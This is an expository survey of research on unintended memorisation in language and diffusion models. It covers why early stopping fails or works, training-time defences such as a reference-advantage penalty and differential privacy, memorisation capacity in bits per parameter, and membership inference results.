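An experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues shows how a healthy validation curve can cause memorisation. They trained models on sets of 2,000 examples. Most were ordinary applications, but 1, 2, 5 or 10% asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the dossier. A model can answer such a question only by storing the number. As a control, they trained other models on only those 20, 40, 100 or 200 examples.

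A model trained only on the favourite-number examples reached its minimum validation loss after one epoch, because nothing in them helped with a new applicant. When the secrets made up 1% of the mixture, the ordinary applications kept lowering the validation loss for about ten epochs, and the model trained on the 20 secrets again in each epoch. At the minimum, the secrets' probability relative to the twin was 66 times as high as in the control for the 70-million-parameter model, and 15 times as high for the 160-million-parameter model. At shares of 5% and 10%, memorisation was about equal in the mixture and the control.

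These figures indicate only the rough size of the effect. In three runs with different random seeds, the smaller model made the secrets 99, 2,459 and 8,671 times as likely as the twin did. The separation scores did not show the effect, because they were close to 1 in both the mixture and the control.

By the usual definition, none of these models was overtrained, since training stopped at the validation minimum. But the other 99% of the data largely determined where that minimum fell. A separate validation curve for the favourite-number examples would probably have turned upwards after the first epoch, as it did when a model was trained on them alone. One could therefore describe the result as overtraining on 1% of the data, hidden by the average. A similar description fits the phone numbers in the essays and the random number in the Penn Treebank. Once a model has learnt that nine digits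 follow "The random number is", it can learn nothing more about them that generalises, even if it still has much to learn about financial news.

Hiding 20 medical cases among 2,000 applications made the diagnoses 4,417 times as likely as under the twin, compared with 5.1 times when the model trained on those cases alone. When the roles were reversed, so that the majority was the task the model could not learn, training stopped after three or four epochs and the minority stayed at chance. The effect also did not appear in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, which learned the majority task within an epoch or two, or when the answer was a long explanation instead of a short diagnosis. The number of repetitions does not fully explain the effect, since a run with a low learning rate continued for 129 epochs without memorising the diagnoses, while the run that reached 4,417 took 24.

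### What else changes the amount memorised

That low-rate run was typical, as memorisation at the validation minimum rose with the *learning rate* in 14 of 15 series of experiments. The number of passes over the data does not fully explain this. On the essays, the smallest model memorised least at the lowest rate, even though it took nine to ten epochs to reach its minimum there and three to five at the higher rates. Closer fit does not fully explain it either. In the medical cases, the separation by probability still differed by 0.3 to 0.4 between the lowest and highest rates when every run had driven its training loss to zero. Measured by TRA, the difference was about 0.1 or less, because the twin trains at the same rate and becomes more confident too. The researchers say they cannot explain why models memorise less at lower rates.

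One test of batch size complicates the 2019 finding that larger batches lead to more memorisation. When each update used a single medical case, one pass through the data led to as much memorisation as seventy epochs in batches of 16 at the same learning rate. On the essays, however, training on one example at a time led to less memorisation than training in ordinary batches.

Smaller training sets led to more memorisation in all three collections. In the applications with the hardest rule, the AUC for separating the target's probability of a secret from the twin's fell from 0.92 with 50 applicants to 0.66 with 2,198. The models trained on small sets did not consistently take more epochs to reach their minimum, so extra repetition cannot fully explain the difference.

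To vary *task difficulty*, the researchers kept the dossiers identical but derived the portal number from them by five different rules, ranging from a small lookup table to the remainder after dividing a sum of six terms. Models learnt the easiest rule, taking 15 to 53 epochs to reach their minimum, and had memorised little by then. With the other four rules, which they never learnt, they reached their minimum within ten epochs and memorised the numbers if training continued. With the second-hardest rule, the two larger models eventually reproduced 15 to 20% of the training applicants' numbers from the name and application number alone, and none for new applicants. A model thus mainly stores what it cannot derive, which puts phone numbers at risk because they cannot be worked out from the rest of a record.

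*Model size* had no consistent effect on memorisation at the validation minimum. On the essays, the billion-parameter model memorised the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, but trained at a tenth of that rate, it memorised less than the 70-million-parameter model. Borkar and colleagues found a regular increase with size when they fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch. The share of sequences that the models copied exactly grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83, so a tenfold increase in size multiplied memorisation by about 2.5 to 7. The largest model had also memorised 93 to 95% of what the smallest had. The researchers' recipe gives one learning rate, which may explain why the increase was so regular, and the trend may not hold for developers who lower the rate for larger models.

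### Penalising the advantage

Because TRA is differentiable, a training program can work against it directly. *TRAP* is short for "target reference advantage penalty", which changes the loss on each token to

−ln Pr(token under the target) + w × max(0, TRA of the token − c).

The twin trains first, in the ordinary way, and then stays fixed. The penalty leaves a token's gradient unchanged while the token's advantage is below the threshold c, and multiplies it by 1 − w above that, so nobody has to mark which tokens are sensitive. With w = 1, the target model stops learning the token, and with w = 2, training lowers the token's probability as strongly as it would otherwise have raised it. If all L tokens of a secret stay within the threshold, the target can make the secret at most e^(L × c) times as likely as the twin does, which is a factor of 1.65 for ten tokens and c = 0.05.

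The researchers compared the penalty with about a dozen other methods, stopping each run at its own validation minimum. The table gives results for two of the tests: a billion-parameter model trained on 20 medical cases, and a 160-million-parameter model trained on the mixture with 1% favourite numbers. In the table, memorisation is the highest separation that any score achieved. Without any defence, the loss on new records was 2.28 in the first test and 0.012 in the second. For the penalty, c is 0.

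| Method | Medical cases: loss | Medical cases: memorisation | Favourite numbers: loss | Favourite numbers: memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (0.3) | 2.29 | 0.88 | 0.0115 | 0.98 |
| Dropout (10%) | 2.07 | 0.84 | 0.0103 | 0.96 |
| Goldfish loss | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.0254 | 0.72 |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 3.11 | 0.24 | 0.0070 | 0.51 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 16; ε = 64) | 3.93 | 0.18 | 0.0497 | 0.14 |
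| Penalty, w = 2 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 0.0149 | 0.08 |
| Penalty, w = 4 | 2.92 | 0.24 | 0.0197 | 0.06 |

Weight decay and dropout, the classic remedies for overfitting, left most of the memorisation in place, even where they improved the loss. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that weight decay lowered the minimum validation loss of a model trained on 5% of the Penn Treebank but did not affect exposure.

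Differential privacy did prevent memorisation, but it raised the loss substantially. It also protected less well at large values of ε than in the 2019 experiments, where exposure stayed near chance even at ε = 10⁹. On the favourite numbers, a model with ε = 256 still had a separation of 0.51. The strong protection seen in 2019 at values of ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee therefore does not carry over to every model and dataset.

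The penalty gave the best compromise in most of the tests, although the reduction in performance varied. Removing nearly all the memorisation of favourite numbers worsened performance by about 0.003 nats, whereas similar protection in the medical cases worsened it by 0.64 nats. On the essays, LoRA alone did well, and LoRA with the penalty did best. Results below about 0.26 are indistinguishable from chance in both tests, so the table cannot be used to rank the strongest methods. The penalty offers no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. The released model is trained on only half of the records, though it still compared well with methods that used all of them.

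The reference model has to have learned the task without being trained on the record. When the pretrained model replaced the twin as the reference, the penalty suppressed everything the target would learn from fine-tuning, and the target lost accuracy while still memorising.

The memorisation left after early stopping is less alarming in a study of real hospital records, at least when the secrets are not part of the answer. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used a form of LoRA and early stopping to fine-tune the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write follow-up plans from German discharge summaries. Patients' and doctors' names could appear in the input but not in the plans. They then prompted the model with the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. Over several runs, the fine-tuned model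 completed 46 names on average, and the best defence, differential privacy, reduced this to 27. They conclude that even the most effective methods cut direct memorisation by only about 40%.

But the model had already completed 25 names before fine-tuning, so differential privacy removed most of what fine-tuning had added. With each distinct name counted once, the model completed 15 before fine-tuning and 14 after it, which suggests that many of the completions were guesses at common names. The result agrees with Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that models barely memorise a code they can read in the input. A secret's contribution to the loss seems to matter as much as when training stops.

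### Why exposure peaked in 2019

The 2019 overtraining run and the fine-tuning study both found that memorisation rose while validation loss was falling, if similar items are compared, such as a random number in financial news and a phone number in an essay. Their results differ only after the validation minimum. In the 2019 run, estimated exposure peaked at the minimum, at epoch 10, whereas the fine-tuning curves continue to rise long after it.

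The ceiling on exposure probably explains much of this. The exact value could not rise after epoch 10, and the fitted estimate can fall while the canary stays just as likely. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a similar artefact in their standardised score, which divides by a measure of the model's uncertainty and can fall as the model becomes almost certain of a token. It fell for the largest models trained on 20 medical cases, while the other three scores stayed high. Their separation measure also has a ceiling, at 1, which may partly explain the levelling-off at ten times the minimum.

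The number of secrets also matters. A single canary can't rise any further once it ranks first, but an average over hundreds of records keeps rising until the last one is memorised. If one record reached its maximum at epoch 5, another at epoch 10 and so on up to epoch 50, the average would rise for 50 epochs even if no single record took that long to go from unknown to memorised. The 2019 run also ended at four times the epoch of its minimum, well before the point where the later curves level off.

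The third difference is that the 2019 network was trained from scratch. It had to learn English spelling and grammar from a quarter of a megabyte of text, so it had passed over the canary ten times by its validation minimum. A pretrained model has already learned the language. In the medical cases it reached its minimum after as little as a third of an epoch, before it had processed most of the records even once, so far more memorisation was still to come. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the news models in Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual experiments were also trained from scratch, and their memorisation kept growing long after validation accuracy had begun to fall.

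No experiment has varied these three conditions one at a time. A simple test would be to repeat the 2019 run alongside an otherwise identical run without the canary, and plot the difference between the log-probabilities the two networks assign to the canary. If the difference kept growing after epoch 10, the peak would be an artefact of how exposure is estimated. If it shrank, the network would have begun to forget the number.

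## Counting memorised bits: capacity, dataset size and double descent

A difference between two log-probabilities is a number of bits, and bits add up over a training set, so researchers can ask how much a network has memorised in total and how much it could memorise. Morris and colleagues tried to measure both in *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

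Morris and colleagues object to extraction as proof of memorisation for much the same reason as Ghosh and colleagues, because a good language model can work out the answer to a sum even if that sum also occurs in its training data. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on a large enough deduplicated dataset completed passages from it hardly more often than passages from the test set, and they attribute those completions to generalisation. This finding covers only text without duplicates, so it doesn't apply to cases like the repeated Reddit links in GPT-2.

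### Memorisation as a saving in bits

Their definition compares the trained model with a reference model that represents the true distribution of the data:

unintended memorisation = H(data | reference) − H(data | reference and trained model).

H(data | reference) is the average number of bits needed to describe the training data to someone who already has the reference model. The second term is the average number needed if they also have the trained model. The difference is the information about this particular dataset that only the trained model provides. Any information about the data that both models contain counts as generalisation.

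For a single text, the theoretical version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that this is not computable in general. Morris and colleagues therefore estimate it from likelihoods. A compression program that has access to a language model can encode a text in about as many bits as the text's log-perplexity, and someone with two models can use whichever gives the shorter code. So

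memorised bits = log-perplexity under the reference − the smaller of the two log-perplexities.

Some invented figures show how this works:

| Text | Bits under reference | Bits under trained model | Memorised bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42" after "17 + 25 =" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A random seven-digit number | 23.3 | 3.3 | 20 |
| A paragraph of ordinary news | 300 | 260 | 40 |
| A second such paragraph | 300 | 310 | 0 |

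The sum counts as zero even though the model would output it every time. The first news paragraph counts twice as much as the number, although no attacker could extract it at 260 bits. The new sense of memorisation is therefore much broader than Carlini and colleagues' sense, which excludes ordinary, in-distribution text.

Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so for real text a strong language model has to serve as the reference, and the number of memorised bits measured depends on which model is chosen.

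The count is closely related to overfitting. With a perfect reference, the average number of bits that a trained model saves on a training example, counting losses as negative savings, is

(test loss − training loss) − (test loss − reference loss).

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, and the second is how far the model falls short of the best possible predictions. If the gap is 5 bits per example and the shortfall is 3, the average saving is 2. Since the shortfall cannot be negative, the average saving cannot exceed the gap.

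### How many bits fit into a parameter

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. The reference is known exactly because every token is equally likely. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The models memorised small datasets completely, so the number of memorised bits rose with the amount of data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 5,100 complete strings.

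Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter increased the amount of data that models held by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

If the transformer estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for LSTMs, the small LSTM that Carlini and colleagues trained on the Penn Treebank could store about 270 kilobytes, a sixth of the compressed corpus. That would confirm their claim that the network could not have memorised the whole corpus. But limited capacity does little to protect a secret, because a nine-digit canary needs only 30 bits, about 1/72,000 of the network's capacity.

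The experiment provides no evidence about early stopping, because memorising one random string cannot help a model predict another, so validation loss on such data has no useful minimum at which to stop. The plateau shows how much a network can memorise after long training, but not when memorisation happens in an ordinary run.

Other estimates of capacity are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on invented biographies. In their own experiments, Basareh and colleagues used random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest network that could recall every fact in a set. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used models trained on strings of 100 random bits,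 some repeated far more often than others. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels.

| Study | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact repeated 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact repeated 100 times | 1 |
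| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, six largest sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits | 0.5 to 1 |

The figures differ partly because the studies count memorisation differently. Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall of the whole set, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partial knowledge of a string. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, and their training loss was still falling slowly at the end. Training length also matters, as the two results for biographies show. All the figures are lower bounds on what a network of a given size could hold, because a better training method might store more.

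Basareh and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including that of Morris and colleagues, for tuning too few settings and training too briefly. With a fixed number of training steps, each example in a large dataset is repeated fewer times, so a plateau may partly reflect too little training. They allowed up to 40,000 passes over the data and found that the number of facts a network could recall grew exponentially with its width. Whether this contradicts a fixed number of bits per parameter depends on which parameters one counts. Each entity in their data had its own entry in the embedding table, so the table grew with the number of facts. In the network for the largest set, 49,920 facts, only 4,617 of about 321,000 parameters lay outside the table. This network stored 152 bits for each parameter outside the table, but 2.2 for each parameter overall. When they counted all the parameters,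 the ratio levelled off at a little over 2, which agrees with a roughly constant capacity, though not with the value of 3.6.

The exact value matters to anyone using it to estimate a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the number of parameters in undisclosed models from the facts they know, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The random-data experiments alone give a wider range.

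### Larger models also memorise faster

Capacity may help to explain why larger models need fewer repetitions, as Tirumala and colleagues had observed. Song and Ye found that the time their models took to memorise a set of random labels depended almost entirely on f, the share of the model's estimated capacity that the labels would fill:

epochs needed ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 × f).

The formula gives about 37 epochs at f = 0.1 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. A larger model memorises the same data sooner because the data fills a smaller share of its capacity. The formula is an empirical fit to small transformers for f up to about 0.5.

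Models also get better at memorising with practice. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training strings partway through a run with new random ones. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, but the models memorised the second set much faster than the first. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, could memorise some of the new strings after a single appearance. Since the strings had no structure in common, the models must have learnt something about memorising itself. This is partly because the attention layer learnt to pass on a reusable description of whichever string the model was processing, while the layers after it stored the particular strings. When the researchers restored the old versions of those later layers, the model recovered some of the first set, which it had forgotten.

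A similar effect could partly explain Huang and colleagues' finding that later Pythia checkpoints memorised new text better than earlier ones, even when the tokens were shuffled. If so, a model's ability to memorise can improve while its validation loss is falling.

### Real text and double descent

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages of 64 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. They removed duplicates a second time after cutting the text into passages, because repeated passages would have distorted the count. On small datasets, the models again memorised as much as they could hold. As the datasets grew beyond the models' capacity, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise.

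The abstract's statement that models "memorize until their capacity fills" refers to what happens as the dataset gets larger. Each point on the curve is a separately trained model, and the horizontal axis is the size of the dataset. The result does not mean that a large language model memorises in the first part of its training and generalises in the rest.

The same experiments showed double descent, in which test error peaks and then falls a second time as models grow. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* places the peak where models are barely able to fit the training set. The paper behind it, *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), showed that the pattern also appears during training, and that in some cases more training data makes a model worse. This can happen because a model that can easily fit a small dataset may barely be able to fit a larger one, so the extra data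 moves it to the peak.

Morris and colleagues found that double descent begins when the information in the dataset, measured in bits, starts to exceed the model's capacity. For example, a model with a million parameters can store about 18,000 passages separately if each takes 200 bits. With more passages than that, it can't store them all separately, and it can keep lowering the loss only by using what they have in common. Morris and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of why generalisation starts at that point.

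This explanation is incomplete. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, write that the causes are still not well understood in general. They trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. Near the peak, a single network had an average test loss of 8.66 nats because it gave high probabilities to wrong classes on new images. Giving all ten classes the same probability would have produced a loss of 2.30 nats (ln 10). When Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predictions of eight networks, trained with added noise to sample many plausible solutions, the loss was 2.30 nats and the peak disappeared. Capacity may determine where the peak lies, but the peak's height depends on how predictions are made from what the networks have learnt.

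The preprint of *How much can language models memorize?* also said that "grokking" begins when capacity fills, but the abstract of the ICML version no longer uses the word. Grokking means that a network fits its training data early and does well on new data only much later. Song and Ye tested whether capacity predicts grokking, using small transformers that learnt division modulo a prime number. Models whose estimated capacity was well above the size of the dataset often generalised at once, without a phase of pure memorisation. Grokking began roughly at the model size where memorising an equal amount of random data became faster than learning the rule.

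In double descent over epochs, test error rises and then falls again within one training run, so the first rise does not prove that the model has passed its best point and is overtrained. This matters less for language models because, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is not expected with early stopping and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

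### Predicting membership inference

Since a model's capacity is limited, more training data leaves fewer bits for each example. Morris and colleagues turned this into a scaling law for membership inference. Their attacker flags a passage as training data if its loss is below a threshold. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that are training data with the share of training passages that are flagged. In this setup, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attacker scores 1. The score rises along an S-shaped curve as the ratio of capacity to the number of training examples grows.

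They fitted the law on small models and then tested it on two GPT-2-sized models, using datasets chosen to give predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95.

| Capacity per passage | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The predictions were close at both ends of the curve and too high in the middle, where it is steepest. Modern models are far beyond the low end. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about a billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens in its main training stage. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 0.06 bits per 64-token passage. The law therefore predicts that an attacker cannot tell whether the average passage was in such a model's training data.

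The prediction applies to an attacker who uses only the loss. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, gave the attacker 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the candidate examples. Against models with up to a billion parameters, trained for one epoch on the recommended amount of data, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is clearly better than guessing but unreliable. Training for ten epochs raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters.

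### The average passage and the rare one

An average of 0.06 bits per passage can come from very different distributions, which the law cannot distinguish. If OLMo 2 spread its capacity evenly, every passage would become about 4% more likely and none would be at risk. If it used all its capacity on one passage in 10,000, each of those would receive about 580 bits, more than enough for a word-for-word copy of most texts. The limit on capacity does not conflict with Brown and colleagues' theorem on necessary memorisation, because the theorem applies only to learners whose error is close to the lowest achievable.

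Morris and colleagues found that the memorised bits are unevenly spread. In a model trained on more text than it could hold, the most strongly memorised passages were typically those with the rarest words, many of them in languages other than English. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues similarly found that texts with rarer words were more vulnerable to membership inference. Removing duplicates also took out the text that models memorise most readily. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other data and training methods.

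Testing individual documents in a large model is difficult because, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, members and non-members are always different sentences, so they differ in more than membership. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, addressed this by randomising which documents went into training. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, replacing parts of the data with one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The released model, which had trained on the original data, served as the reference.

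Training once on a new document lowered the model's loss on it by an average of 0.022 nats per token, or about 2 bits over 64 tokens. This is about 35 times the even share of capacity. Recency probably explains much of the difference, because the documents came in the last stage of training and the effect faded quickly. For documents planted in the first sixth of that stage, the effect had fallen at least 79% from its measured peak by the end.

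Even so, an attacker with this ideal reference had an AUC of 0.767 and identified only 3.8% of the training documents at a 1% false positive rate. Combining evidence from several documents makes detection easier, and thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

Repetition had a much larger effect. In a separate set of scientific papers, the drop in loss grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At the same false positive rate, the attacker identified 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These percentages are rough, since there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. But eight copies were enough to make most papers identifiable, even though they were a tiny fraction of the 4 trillion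 tokens and the model's average training passage is not identifiable.

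## Image and diffusion models: where early stopping fails and where it works

Carlini and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on text and left image models to later work. Early stopping has since failed to prevent memorisation in image classifiers, which still responded to a detail that had appeared in only one training picture when they were stopped at the validation minimum. It has worked in diffusion models, which produced no copies of their training pictures if training stopped early enough.

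### A letter in the corner of one picture

Hospitals remove patients' names from X-ray films before using them as training data, but they can miss one. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, imitated this mistake by putting a five-by-five-pixel letter "A" in the top-left corner of a single training picture. They used the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They kept the version of the network with the lowest validation loss from each training run.

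A classifier only outputs probabilities for labels, so nobody can prompt it to reproduce the letter. Hartley and Tsaftaris instead measured how much the letter changes the classifier's predictions on pictures from a different collection. They made one version of each picture x with the letter and another with a random patch of the same size. Then they compared the predictions using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

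M = average KL(prediction for x ‖ prediction for x with the letter) − average KL(prediction for x ‖ prediction for x with a random patch).

A positive M means the letter affects the predictions more than random patches do. The researchers count this as memorisation because the network could only have learnt about the letter from one picture.

In the first test, on MNIST with a simple network, none of 15 models trained on clean data had a positive score, while 8 of 15 trained with the letter did. The effect was small. In a later test of the same network, the highest-scoring MNIST picture had a divergence of 0.021 for the letter and 0.017 for random patches. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding divergences were 0.058 and 0.028.

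Hartley and Tsaftaris then added regularisers. Data augmentation means training on altered versions of each picture, such as shifted or rotated ones. Batch normalisation rescales the network's internal values for each batch. The table shows the average M for the simple network on the first two collections and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Regulariser | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
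|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0013 | 0.0093 | 0.018 |
| Dropout | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.38 |
| Data augmentation | 0.0033 | 0.0065 | 0.13 |
| Dropout and augmentation | 0.0013 | 0.029 | 0.44 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.039 | 0.00097 | 1.7 |

As in the 2019 tests of dropout and weight decay, the regularisers did not eliminate memorisation. Hartley and Tsaftaris say that regularisers make memorisation more likely, but the table can't establish this, because the averages include only pictures with a positive score. If a regulariser pushed nine out of ten scores below zero and doubled the tenth, the average could rise even though memorisation had become rarer.

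The score also requires the tester to know the letter, its size and its position. It can show that a network has stored something about a known name, but not that someone who doesn't know the name could extract it. A follow-up study, *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* (Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), reports that memorisation is more likely when the feature is an instance of a rare concept.

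### Why a perfectly trained diffusion model copies

A diffusion model learns to predict original pictures from copies with varying amounts of random noise added. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, write out the prediction that would minimise the training loss. For a noisy picture y, it is a weighted average of the training pictures xᵢ:

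best prediction = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² ÷ 2σ²),

where σ is the strength of the noise. Suppose y lies at a distance of 3σ from one training picture and 5σ from the next. The nearer picture then has e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of the other, so the best prediction is practically the nearer picture itself. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore generate nothing but copies. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out the contrast with classifiers, which can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new pictures.

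### When copying begins

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained diffusion models with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. At regular intervals during training, they generated 32,768 images with each model. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

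In experiments by Favero and colleagues, training and validation loss at first fell together, then diverged as the models began to copy training pictures. The number of steps before this happened was roughly proportional to the number of training pictures. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. When the researchers stopped training the model with the largest set as the losses diverged, they found no copies among 32,768 generated pictures. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 11,000.

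Two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise until the losses diverged, so up to that point neither depended much on the particular faces in its training set. In a diffusion model for text, the loss also fell before copying began, and the delay was again proportional to the size of the training set.

The test closest to practice used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned version 2.1 on 8,192 captioned pictures and generated 200 pictures at each of two checkpoints. At step 8,192, after 16 passes over the data, the generated pictures resembled their nearest training pictures about as closely as pictures in the collection resemble each other. At step 262,144, after 512 passes, the similarity had doubled, and some of the generated pictures were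 recognisable copies. A sample of 200 pictures could easily have missed a copying rate below 1% at the earlier checkpoint.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, independently found the same proportionality and distinguished two time scales. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on sets of small greyscale images of faces. It generated good pictures after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the size of the training set, and began to copy training images after about 300 × n steps, where n is the number of images in the set. Training could stop anywhere between 100,000 and 300,000 steps with 1,000 faces, and between 100,000 and 3 million with 10,000 faces. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would begin before the pictures were good. Training and test loss began to diverge some time before the first copies appeared, which gives developers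 a margin of safety.

Repetition alone does not explain the delay. With a fixed batch size, doubling the training set also doubles the number of steps in each pass, so copying could start later if it began after a certain number of passes. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the entire training set in every step, so that at any given step every model had processed each picture equally often. The models with larger training sets still began to copy later.

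Favero and colleagues explain the delay with kernel regression, a simplified model of how a network learns. In this model, the error in each component of the solution shrinks as e^(−λ × steps), so a component with a small λ takes a long time to learn. For features that the pictures share, λ does not depend on the number of training pictures, n, but for details specific to one picture it is proportional to 1/n, because that picture makes up only 1/n of the data. With ten times as many pictures, the details of each one therefore take about ten times as long to learn, while the shared features take no longer.

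### What the average loss can detect

The classifier and diffusion results are compatible because they concern different amounts of memorisation. A classifier can store a letter from one picture out of tens of thousands without noticeably changing the average loss on training or test pictures, much as the favourite numbers in the fine-tuning experiment were hidden among ordinary job applications. The diffusion experiments mainly measured the copying of typical training pictures. When a model begins to copy these, the copying affects much of the training set, so the average training loss falls while the average loss on new pictures rises.

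Validation loss doesn't always rise, even when a model copies widely from its training data. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained six models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures. Validation loss fell throughout training in all six, while copies rose to 100% of the output in every model except the one with the most training pictures. Waiting for validation loss to reach a minimum would therefore never have stopped the training. The rule that Favero and colleagues used might still have worked, because it depends on the gap between training and validation loss, which can widen while both are falling.

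Sule and colleagues propose watching the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes when the picture changes slightly. Training would stop when the relative difference

|training curvature − validation curvature| ÷ training curvature

exceeds a chosen threshold. On a small set of faces, the two curvatures parted just as copying began to accelerate. On ImageNet, the difference peaked at around step 100,000, when most of the models were already copying, so the threshold would have to be well below the peak. The curvature for an individual picture did not predict how often the model copied it.

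Developers often judge image models by their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. FID does not reliably detect copying either. Marion and Wu found that it was almost the same whether they compared the output with training or test pictures, even after the model had begun to copy.

A count of complete copies can miss earlier stages of memorisation. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar and checked how often fragments of the output occurred in the training data. They corrected for chance with

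λ = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share).

If 30% of all valid fragments occur in the training data but 44% of the model's fragments do, λ is 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 0.2, as if the model copied a fifth of its fragments. λ rose before complete copies became detectable. Early stopping generally prevented the most common fragments from dominating the output, because test loss rose first. But the rise in test loss and the dominance of common fragments could be close together, so a developer who saves checkpoints infrequently might miss the right moment to stop.

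### Duplicates and outliers

Duplicates can make a diffusion model copy a few pictures while it generalises from the rest. López Amado and colleagues trained a model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, with 64 of them each repeated between 2 and 800 times. The repeated pictures made up 20% of the training examples but accounted for a third of the model's output. In a test of how firmly the model retained pictures, the training pictures that weren't repeated were almost indistinguishable from new ones. The gap between training and held-out loss was only about 5%, compared with 0.8% for a similar model trained without the duplicates. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) also reports that models memorise duplicated pictures while generalising from the others.

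The kernel argument suggests that early stopping would protect duplicated pictures less well. A picture with 100 copies has 100 times the usual share of the data, so a model should learn its details about 100 times sooner, possibly long before the average losses diverge. López Amado and colleagues trained for a fixed 500,000 steps, so their experiment does not test this prediction.

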